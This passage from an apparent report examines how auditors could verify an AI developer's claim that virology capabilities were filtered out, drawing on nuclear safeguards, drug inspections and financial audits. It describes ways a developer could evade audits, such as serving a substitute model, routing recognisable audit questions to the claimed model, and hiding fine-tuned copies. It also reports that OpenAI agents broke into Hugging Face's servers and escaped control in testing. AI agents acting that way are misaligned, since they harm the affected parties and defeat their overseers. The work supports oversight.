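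An auditor who has the weights can also run the model and statistically compare its outputs with those of the public service, without the developer's help. The outputs will rarely match exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with randomness turned off, and none of the replies matched those from their own copies of the models. A statistical test therefore has to tolerate differences in hardware and settings.

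*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each of a service's replies would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, then counts the replies that still look out of place. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service fees. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a simulated service replaced 10% of its answers with another model's, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings.

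One of the test's failures resembles the case that would worry an auditor of a removal claim. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from its developer's platform and used with ordinary settings. The test never detected the substitute when it supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. An unfiltered version of a model could be just as similar to the filtered version, and might differ noticeably only on virology.

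The auditor would therefore have to include virology questions in the comparison, but these would be the easiest for a developer to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could detect unusual audit questions and send them to the model it claims to use. To make this harder, the auditor could send the questions from ordinary customer accounts, a few at a time and mixed with unrelated requests.

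## Evidence from outside the developer's control

Most of the checks described so far start from material the developer supplied, such as a list of documents, a folder of results or a set of weights. Nuclear inspectors, drug regulators and financial auditors have had to look beyond the records they were given, usually after a scandal showed the records were false or incomplete.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

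The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration. A declaration is correct if the listed material is present in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The agency has the right and obligation to verify both, according to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020).

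Until 1991 the agency mostly verified the correctness of what states declared. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reforms, explains in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors checked a state's first report and then each declared location, and tacitly assumed that the report was complete. The auditor in the invented example, who reads only documents from the developer's list, likewise assumes that the list is complete.

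Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach. According to Thome (1992), the agency learned about Iraq by inspecting the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that escorts took his colleagues to only two or three facilities there. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid the rest. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute 2004) reports that Iraq did much of its secret weapons work in undeclared buildings at the same centre.

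After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations resolution gave inspectors access to any person, document or place in Iraq. They photographed a plant at Tarmiya that Iraqi officials said had nothing to do with nuclear work. A veteran of the American wartime bomb project looked at the pictures in Vienna and recognised the layout of a uranium enrichment plant like the one at Oak Ridge. He could tell which hall was for the first stage of enrichment and which was for the second. Inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloths and analysed the particles they picked up, a method Baute calls one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

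### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990. A plant separates plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste. Separation also removes americium, which the plutonium then slowly produces again, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated.

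Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, reports that the IAEA's analyses showed North Korea had separated plutonium in several operations, and that the waste did not match the plutonium it had shown inspectors. North Korea must therefore have separated more than it declared, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

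The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared buildings that looked like waste stores, partly hidden by newly planted trees. North Korea called them military sites and refused access. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The samples had proved the country's first report false, but they did not show what a correct report would have contained. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency was never able to verify the first report.

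### South Africa's destroyed documents

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that neither the country's declaration that year nor the IAEA's first verification report in 1992 mentioned the weapons. The IAEA report found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete, although it noted discrepancies in the uranium accounts of two enrichment plants. The inventory may well have been complete, since South Africa had already returned the uranium from the bombs to its civilian stock, but a list of current material did not show what the material had been used for.

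President de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. A week earlier he had ordered its documents destroyed, and staff finished destroying them the day before his speech. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA describes how its team examined thousands of surviving operating records from the plant that had enriched the bomb uranium, and the unexplained difference in the plant's accounts shrank to within normal uncertainty. The atomic energy corporation and the arms company had each recorded transfers of this uranium, so the team could compare their records. It also matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts against logbooks. The team had no transfer records to compare for natural and depleted uranium, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal.

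This succeeded, but it depended on a government that wanted inspectors to succeed. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) draws on his work as an inspector, and his first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before analyzing it thoroughly. This is hard to follow when the evidence is dangerous. The IAEA team recommended destroying the remaining drawings and parts that could help someone build a bomb, and keeping archive records for only three months in case of further questions. An AI developer has a similar problem with the text its filter removes. It could keep a sealed copy until the audit is finished and then destroy it, but later auditors could not re-examine the text.

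### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can sign on top of their basic safeguards agreement. States that sign it must report on every stage of their nuclear work, from uranium mines to waste, as well as on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples away from declared locations. The agency compares all this with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments, and asks the state to explain any inconsistency.

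Rockwood stresses in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency already had the right to check completeness. It lacked routine access. It could demand a special inspection, but Kelley counts only two minor uses of that power in about 50 years and thinks the agency has in practice forfeited it.

Some states objected that nobody can prove a negative. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, agrees that no system gives absolute assurance, but argues that inspectors can look for the signs that secret work would leave. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and it turned out to be right. Finding nothing in 2003 was much more informative than finding nothing during the escorted visits of the 1980s, because by 2003 inspectors had wide access and years of knowledge about the country.

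For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to examine the whole company as well as the listed corpus. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to interview staff and see records of how the company allocates computing power. An auditor could then look for inconsistencies. If the developer says it used no virology journals, but its accounts show a payment to a scientific publisher and its staff directory lists a team preparing biology texts, the auditor has specific questions to ask. There may be innocent answers, such as that the team was building the test questions.

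### Original records and unannounced visits

American drug regulation puts more weight on the original record than on the summary a company prepares from it. Laboratory records must include the complete data from every test. If a company keeps required records on computers, federal rules call for an automatic, time-stamped audit trail showing who created, changed or deleted an entry, and the earlier version must remain readable. An inspector who doubts a figure in a report can trace it back to the instrument that produced it.

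FDA inspectors usually arrive at American factories without warning. For many years they generally announced visits to foreign factories, which gave companies time to tidy up their records. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

A drug company might still prefer to keep inspectors out. Under a 2012 US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an inspection. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so the FDA does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Refusing an inspection is therefore about as bad for the company as failing one. A private auditor of an AI developer has no such power and can demand only what its contract allows.

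An AI auditor could still ask for files without warning. It might ask for the log of files read during one particular hour of one training run. The developer would have to deliver the log and its audit trail the same afternoon. Anyone who wanted to forge the log would have little time to make it consistent with the checkpoints, the machine schedule and the electricity use.

Short deadlines offer less protection against fabricated records than they once did, because a language model can write thousands of plausible log entries in minutes. The auditor should therefore ask for records that can be compared with something fixed earlier, such as hashes the developer has already handed over or a copy at a cloud company. An unannounced request also fails if the records don't exist, and a developer with poor record-keeping may be telling the truth when it says it didn't save them.

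### Fraud at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, sold generic medicines around the world. A manufacturer has to show how long a medicine keeps its strength, both before it goes on sale and at set intervals afterwards. Staff store samples at a specified temperature and humidity and test them after, say, three, six and nine months.

In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay 500 million dollars. According to the US Justice Department's announcement, the company admitted that it had tested some batches of antibiotics weeks or months later than the dates it gave the FDA. Tests that should have been months apart were done on the same day or within a few days of each other. The company had also kept samples for unknown periods in a refrigerator, where a medicine is likely to decay more slowly than under the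 required conditions. The false dates were in annual reports for 2006 and 2007, but the related civil claims covered drugs from 2003 to 2010.

The exposure began inside the company. According to Katherine Eban's 2013 Fortune investigation, *Dirty Medicine*, a manager named Dinesh Thakur reviewed the company's data in 2004 at his superior's request and found invented or missing data for medicines sold in dozens of countries. The superior took the findings to a committee of the board, which did not act on them as he had hoped, and both men left. Thakur wrote to the FDA in 2005. Inspections, warning letters and a ban on importing about 30 of the company's products followed, but the guilty plea came almost eight years after his first letter.

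The problems continued even after that. In January 2014 the FDA banned products from another Ranbaxy factory. Inspectors had found that staff retested failing materials until they passed and did not report the failures, much as in the Barr case.

A regulator reading Ranbaxy's annual reports would have seen a normal series of results. The evidence of fraud was in the dates on the original test records, the contents of a refrigerator and what one employee knew. A developer could do something similar by testing one checkpoint three times and presenting the results as tests after three different stages of training. An auditor could catch this by comparing each test's time-stamped output with the hash of the checkpoint loaded, but not from a table of scores.

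### Wirecard and the missing 1.9 billion euros

Financial auditors can check a company's bank balance by asking the bank. Under the international standard on external confirmation, the auditor must control the whole exchange, which includes deciding what to ask, checking that the address is genuine, sending the request and receiving the reply directly. If the company's managers refuse to allow a request, the auditor must find out why and consider what the refusal implies about the risk of fraud.

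Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large sums in bank accounts that trustees supposedly held for it in Asia. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard said it held up to a billion euros, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself.

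By the time EY audited Wirecard's 2019 accounts, the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. When EY asked the banks themselves to confirm this, they said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were forged. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Four days later the company said that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency the same week.

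EY argued in its defence that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even very thorough procedures may not uncover collusion. There is some truth in this, since a bank employee can also sign a false letter. But when a document reaches the auditor through the company or its trustee, a forgery only has to look convincing to pass. Since 2025 the American standard has generally required auditors to confirm cash with the institution that holds it, or read the balance directly from that institution's records.

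### Computing providers and data suppliers

An auditor could ask the company that rents computers to an AI developer how many machines the developer used and for how long, much as a financial auditor confirms a client's balances directly with its bank. The auditor could then compare the answer with the training runs the developer declared. If the developer paid for enough computing for two large runs but declared only one, the auditor would ask what the rest was used for.

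Smaller omissions would not show up. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Suppose the billion documents in the invented example average 1,000 tokens each, and the developer left another ten million documents of the same length off its list. Training on those would increase the computing used by about 1%, and crashed jobs, idle chips and abandoned experiments can easily account for more than that. A hidden set of 5,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each would add 0.005%.

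A cloud provider usually knows how long its machines ran but not what text they processed. Some developers own their data centres, so there is no outside provider to ask. Others rent from a company that has invested in them, which makes the provider less independent.

Data suppliers could help auditors find the kind of omission that a computing bill would not reveal. If the ten million missing documents came from a scientific publisher, the publisher has an invoice and a record of what it delivered. The auditor can check whether the journals in that record appear in the developer's list. The auditor can find the suppliers by going through the developer's payment records. These are a promising source because the developer keeps them for tax and for its investors, and its financial auditors already test them.

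Invoices cover only purchases, so they would not reveal text from public websites, conversations with users, synthetic data made in-house, or journals that an employee downloaded without paying. A delivery record shows that the developer received the text, but not that it trained a model on it. A supplier that wants to keep a valuable customer may be reluctant to answer the auditor's questions without the developer's permission, so the auditor should obtain that permission for all suppliers at the start. If the developer granted it one supplier at a time, it would learn where the auditor was looking.

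### Interviews with engineers

Several people usually know parts of how a model was trained. An auditor could interview them separately, ask each to list the data sources from memory, and compare the answers with one another and with the official list. If one engineer mentions a journal collection that nobody else did, they may be thinking of an abandoned experiment, but the auditor can then ask for records of it.

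What inspectors learn from interviewing engineers depends partly on who chooses the engineers. Until August 1995, Iraq tended to let inspectors speak only to a "spokesperson" on each technical subject. That month Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it quickly made new declarations and handed over large quantities of documents, and inspectors gained access to all the relevant staff. An AI auditor should choose whom to interview from the change history of the training code, which records who worked on each part, rather than accept the developer's choice.

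Interviews have their own weaknesses. Engineers forget details, and a developer can coach them. In a large company, perhaps nobody knows every source. Baute warns that people can embellish or invent stories that inspectors cannot verify, so inspectors do best to treat an interview statement as a reason to look for a record.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also come forward themselves, as Thakur did. How safe they feel doing so affects how much an auditor learns. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 drew attention to this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company dismissed two researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager, Jasmine Wang. Both researchers had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for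 sharing models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

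The three former employees gave a different account in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. They denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Korbak wrote that the company told him only orally that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said OpenAI had given her for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

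Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee could break a rule on sensitive information while talking to an auditor in good faith. According to the letter, the dismissals have made current employees afraid to speak, and OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's work. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, staff who do not know which disclosures broke the rules may disclose less.

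An auditor can reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with the developer, before the work starts, on a written list of what employees may discuss. The auditor can also let staff contact it without going through their managers. If the developer removes an employee who was helping with the audit, the auditor should ask why and interview that person, since an unexplained departure might mean some evidence is no longer available.

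### Plutonium and text files

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that an AI auditor lacks, because a state cannot make plutonium without using up reactor fuel and producing waste that lasts for decades. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulates how inspectors might use this waste to check a future North Korean declaration. It models a tank containing mixed waste from five or six loads of reactor fuel, and uses the proportions of different isotopes to work out how heavily the reactor had used each load.

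When they began with a false range for that usage, the estimates clustered at the end of the range nearest the true value. Inspectors would have learned that the declaration was wrong and whether it was too high or too low. The method could also distinguish five loads from six, although it revealed little about when the reactor had discharged each one. The measurements were simulated with an assumed error of 5%, so real samples might be harder to interpret.

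Copying a virology paper into a training corpus produces no waste for inspectors to sample and leaves no shortfall in a stock of papers for them to detect. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, whereas a 10,000-token paper takes up about 50 kilobytes, and nobody knows how few such papers would restore a hazardous capability.

The closest equivalent to reactor waste is the model itself, because every document used in training slightly changes the weights. But it is hard to work out from the weights which documents were used. Thudi and colleagues showed that training on different data can produce almost the same weights, and the tests by Hayes and colleagues were little better than chance at telling whether a large model had been trained on a particular text.

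The contrast with plutonium can be overstated. Despite the physical evidence, North Korea kept its secret by refusing access and mixing up its fuel. A large company may also find it harder than it expects to erase a file completely, because copies tend to survive in backups, messages and employees' own folders. But the developer controls most of those copies, and an auditor would have to know they exist.

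The auditor in the invented example could ask the cloud company to keep its own log of the files that the training machines read, starting before the run. If the developer left a folder of journals off its list, the folder would appear in that log. The log would be less useful if someone had first merged the journals into a large file of ordinary web pages, because the auditor would see only that file's name and size. To find out what the file contained, the auditor would need an unaltered copy and a hash, recorded when the machines read the file, to check the copy against.

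## Assertions that rest on the developer's word

Suppose the auditor in the invented example receives everything they could ask for, including a log of every file the training machines read, invoices from every data supplier, and weights to fine-tune. The developer could still have copied the model, fine-tuned the copy on the virology text it removed, and kept the result on another machine. Such fine-tuning cost Maiwald and colleagues less than 80 dollars, and even a much larger sum would go unnoticed in a big company's bills. The auditor cannot sample documents from a run they don't know about or test weights they have never received, so they have only the developer's word that no such copy exists.

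A careful developer may not be able to say truthfully that it has no version of the model with the hazardous capabilities. It may have trained an unfiltered model for comparison, as Chen and colleagues did, and its safety staff may have fine-tuned a copy on hazardous text to test how well the filter holds up. The developer could more realistically name these copies, explain their purpose, list who can use them, and state that there are no others. The auditor can check the named copies but must still take the developer's word that no others exist.

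### Written representations

Financial auditors deal with such matters partly through written representations, which are signed statements from managers to the auditor. International Standard on Auditing 580 sets the rules, and AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018) is the Australian version. In every audit, managers must confirm that they have prepared the accounts properly, recorded all transactions and given the auditor all the relevant information they agreed to provide. The auditor can also ask for representations on particular points, such as the managers' plans for an investment.

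These statements are compulsory because the auditor cannot settle some matters any other way. In AUASB's example, an auditor cannot conclude that managers have provided all the agreed information without asking them whether they have. But the statements are never sufficient evidence by themselves, and even reliable ones do not reduce the auditor's other work.

The IAASB, the international standard-setter, explains in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2008) how it reached this position. It began revising the standard in 2004, partly because of concerns that auditors relied too much on representations. The old standard had required representations on important matters where the auditor could not reasonably expect other evidence to exist. Some commenters wanted to restore that approach, but the board thought it might encourage over-reliance and expected such cases to be extremely rare. An auditor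 who encounters such a case should consider whether the missing evidence affects the audit opinion.

These cases are much more common in removal claims than in financial audits. Payments usually leave records with banks, customers and tax offices, whereas a copied model may leave none outside the company. If an auditor's only evidence that no other copies exist is a signed letter, that evidence is insufficient under the accountants' rule, and so is the evidence for any wider claim that depends on there being no other copies.

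The standard's details are still useful for drafting the letter. Signatories should be responsible for the matter and know about it, and the auditor can ask them to confirm that they made suitable enquiries. For a removal claim, an executive and the head of training could both sign and state which teams they asked and which job records they searched. The auditor could then repeat the search. A manager who arrived partway through the period must still sign for all of it, which would matter if the head of training joined after the run.

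Managers date the representation letter as close as is practical to the date of the auditor's report, and never after it. If the developer trained another copy of the model the following week, the letter would still be true, so the auditor might also want a promise to report new copies.

### When the auditor doubts the signatory

An auditor who doubts the managers' competence, integrity, ethical values or diligence must decide how those doubts affect the reliability of the representations and of the audit evidence in general. For a removal claim, doubts about the person who signs the letter would extend to the document list and the test results if the same person supplied them. If the letter conflicts with other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, reconsider their view of the managers.

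The auditor must disclaim an opinion, or state that they cannot give one, if the managers refuse to provide the compulsory representations or if the auditor doubts the managers' integrity so much that those representations are unreliable.

Most commenters on the 2006 draft opposed an automatic disclaimer because it prevented auditors from judging how serious the problem was. The IAASB kept it, arguing that an auditor cannot confine a possible omission to a particular figure, so the doubt affects the accounts as a whole. An undisclosed copy of a model creates the same difficulty, since the auditor cannot narrow down what it might be able to do.

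An honest exception has milder consequences. If managers write that they have supplied everything except records destroyed in a fire, the auditor must consider how much the lost records matter, but a disclaimer is not automatic. A developer that deleted its raw text to save storage could make a similar exception.

### How much depends on one statement

The probabilities in the following calculations are invented to show how the parts of a conclusion combine. They are not estimates of any developer's honesty.

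Suppose the developer claims that no model it puts into use can help anyone make a viral weapon, and signs a representation that it has no undisclosed copy trained on the removed text. The auditor thinks the representation is true with probability 0.9. If it is true, the auditor's tests make the claim 0.98 likely. If it is false, the claim is only 0.5 likely, since the hidden copy might be in use or might be an abandoned experiment. The overall probability is

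0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932.

Of the remaining 6.8 percentage points of doubt, 5 come from the chance that the developer's representation is false and 1.8 from the limits of the tests. Perfect tests of the auditor's copy of the model would remove the 1.8 points but provide no evidence about any other copy.

| Case | Representation true | Claim true if representation true | Claim true if representation false | Overall |
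|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Perfect tests | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| More trust in the representation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| A hidden copy would rarely matter | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last row suggests how to make progress without knowing whether the developer is honest. If protected hardware ensured that the public service could load only weights whose hash the auditor had recorded, a hidden copy could not reach customers through that service. This would not make the developer's assertion more likely to be true, but less would depend on it.

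A conclusion may also depend on several representations. If it depends on three independent ones, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.73. If the conclusion is again only 0.5 likely when any of them is false, its overall probability falls to 0.85. But if a single dishonest manager would falsify either all three or none, the overall probability stays at 0.93.

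### Evidence the developer picked

Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that a claim is true and then reads a clean file. If the claim is true, a clean file would appear 95% of the time. If it is false but the developer picked the file, a clean file would still appear 80% of the time, because the developer can usually find something clean to show. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the even odds by 1.19 gives 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%.

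Suppose instead that the auditor picks the file, and that a false claim would produce a clean file only 20% of the time. The ratio is then 4.75, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 83%, even if the auditor reads the same pages. About nine files picked by the developer would have the same effect as one picked by the auditor. That estimate assumes the nine are independent, which is unlikely if one person selected them all to make the same impression.

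The same calculation applies to a signature. Suppose managers would sign a true representation 99% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. If the auditor initially thinks the representation is 90% likely to be true, a signature raises that to only 91%, but a refusal lowers it to 47%. This fits the IAASB's view that a refusal is strong evidence of unresolved problems, even if everything had seemed satisfactory. A signature is more informative when managers are less willing to sign a false representation.

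### Penalties in California and New York

Penalties for false statements can make people less willing to make them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies powers to check their claims.

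*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about its management of that risk. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A false claim that a model's viral weapons capabilities were removed could therefore break the law. A false claim in a letter to an auditor might too, since the ban is not limited to published statements.

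However, the law applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover a narrow protein model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere, and a developer might argue that this exclusion covers virology from published journals.

The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, which lawmakers reduced from ten million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above that threshold, one million dollars is about 18 hours of revenue. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one false statement would be at most 100,000 dollars.

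New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains a similar ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

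Older laws may also apply. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken safety commitments that SB 53 makes binding. But when California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards for experimental models, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. These allegations have not been proven. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

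Part of the dispute is about whether OpenAI's disclosures were complete. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If this is right, even a state official with subpoena power, which private auditors lack, had trouble getting a full account.

Penalties deter lies only if someone might discover the lie. An employee would be the most likely person to discover a hidden copy. SB 53 bars retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside auditors, so an employee who knew about a hidden copy would have clearer protection under SB 53 for telling the Attorney General than for telling the auditor. Lawmakers also removed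 contractors from the protection.

### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

A manager who signs a false representation may know that it is false, may not have checked, or may have checked properly and still been wrong. SB 53 exempts a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A lie fails the first condition, and a careless statement fails the second even if it is sincere. A mistake made after a proper search should qualify for the exemption.

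New York's ban on false statements seems to be no longer limited to those made "knowingly". National Law Review included that limit, which would exclude careless statements, in its summary of what appears to be the earlier version of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended law does not include it.

The difference affects how much a penalty can achieve. Suppose 100 developers sign a representation and ten of the statements are false, of which two are lies, five are careless and three are honest mistakes. Suppose also that a penalty would persuade one liar not to sign, and would lead three of the careless developers to search properly, find the extra copy and not sign. Then 96 developers would sign and six statements would be false, so a signed statement would be true about 94% of the time instead of 90%. In the earlier calculation, this would raise the overall probability to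 0.95, as much as perfect tests would.

A larger penalty might stop the other liar, but it would not prevent the three honest mistakes. Preventing those requires better searches, such as a second team looking through the company's storage for model files. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers shows how such a mistake could arise. Before the company discovered the gap, a manager could have sincerely signed a statement that the classifiers covered everything. Whether that would have been reasonable depends on what the manager had checked.

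Severe penalties can also backfire, because they give a developer that discovers an error after signing a reason to keep quiet. They may lead its lawyers to weaken the statement to "we are not aware of any other copies". The accounting standard permits such wording if the signatories have suitable responsibilities and knowledge. An auditor should be more cautious if the signatories could easily have checked for other copies and did not.

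### Personal certification and reputation

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its regular financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can lead to up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully to up to 20. A prison sentence would matter a great deal to executives who might care little about a fine the company pays. Many therefore ask each subordinate to certify the part of the report that subordinate is responsible for. An AI developer could likewise ask the people who run data collection, training and model storage to certify their own parts of the work.

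It can be hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, blamed his subordinates for a large accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The engineer who managed the training run would find it harder than the chief executive to plead ignorance about a removal claim, but may have less power to make other teams search their records, which is a reason to have both sign.

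AI executives may already face some personal legal risk. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. The case does not depend on a personal certification, but a signed one would make it easier to establish who said what.

The risk to reputation can discourage false statements without a court case. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But EY approved Wirecard's accounts and remains one of the world's largest accounting firms. Reputation also suffers only when a false statement is exposed, and a hidden copy of a model might never be found. Former colleagues can at least recognise a false statement if it is precise and comes from a named person.

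### Can verification do without trust?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing shifts trust rather than eliminating it. People who distrust a company have to trust its auditor, who often relies on the company's internal controls instead of examining the work directly.

Proposals for AI auditing give this view considerable support. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. According to the Transparency Coalition, California has passed a law that creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. These measures may make auditors more reliable, but the public then has to trust the overseers and the registrar. Technical methods move trust too. With Liu and Sharma's sealed program, the auditor trusts the program's protection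 against tampering instead of the developer's account of training. Power also warned that organisations reshape their work to make it easy to audit. A developer could focus on tidy logs because auditors ask for them, even if a better search for hidden copies would do more for safety.

Other researchers want verification that does not depend on the developer's honesty, which is the aim of the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose. They consider that level out of reach for now, but some narrower checks already work without trusting the developer. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and see what it learns, and comparing hashes shows whether two files match.

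Moving trust can also be worthwhile. A chip maker that sells to many developers has little to gain and much to lose from helping one of them hide a training run. Suppose a false representation would require the developer and the chip maker to collude, and this raises the auditor's confidence in the developer's representation from 0.9 to 0.99. The remaining doubt in the earlier calculation then falls from 6.8 points to about 2.5, a larger improvement than perfect tests would bring. The auditor therefore has good reason to prefer the new arrangement, even if Power is right that the auditor is still trusting someone.

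How much outsiders can verify depends on what the developer would need to break its word. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a system that accounted for every large group of chips could eventually make a secret run very difficult. Fine-tuning an existing copy on a few thousand papers takes far less equipment, and it is hard to see how such a system could cover every machine capable of it. To rule out a hidden copy fine-tuned this way, auditors will probably still depend on employees who are willing to speak and managers who refuse to sign a false statement.

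## Who sets the auditor's access and what may be published

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the developer agree on which models, records and staff the auditor may examine, for how long, and who decides on requests for more. They also agree on what the auditor may publish and what the developer may cut. These terms limit the evidence the auditor can gather and how much of it anyone else can see.

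Most of the agreements made public in 2026 concern how models behave and how well developers monitor them. None of those described below covered an audit of a claim that hazardous capabilities were removed. Their rules on access requests, interviews and redactions could apply to such an audit with little change. A ban on publishing results about unreleased models would do more damage in a removal audit, because it could cover the unfiltered model that an auditor most needs for comparison.

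### OpenAI's right to approve METR's report

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. It also answered a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

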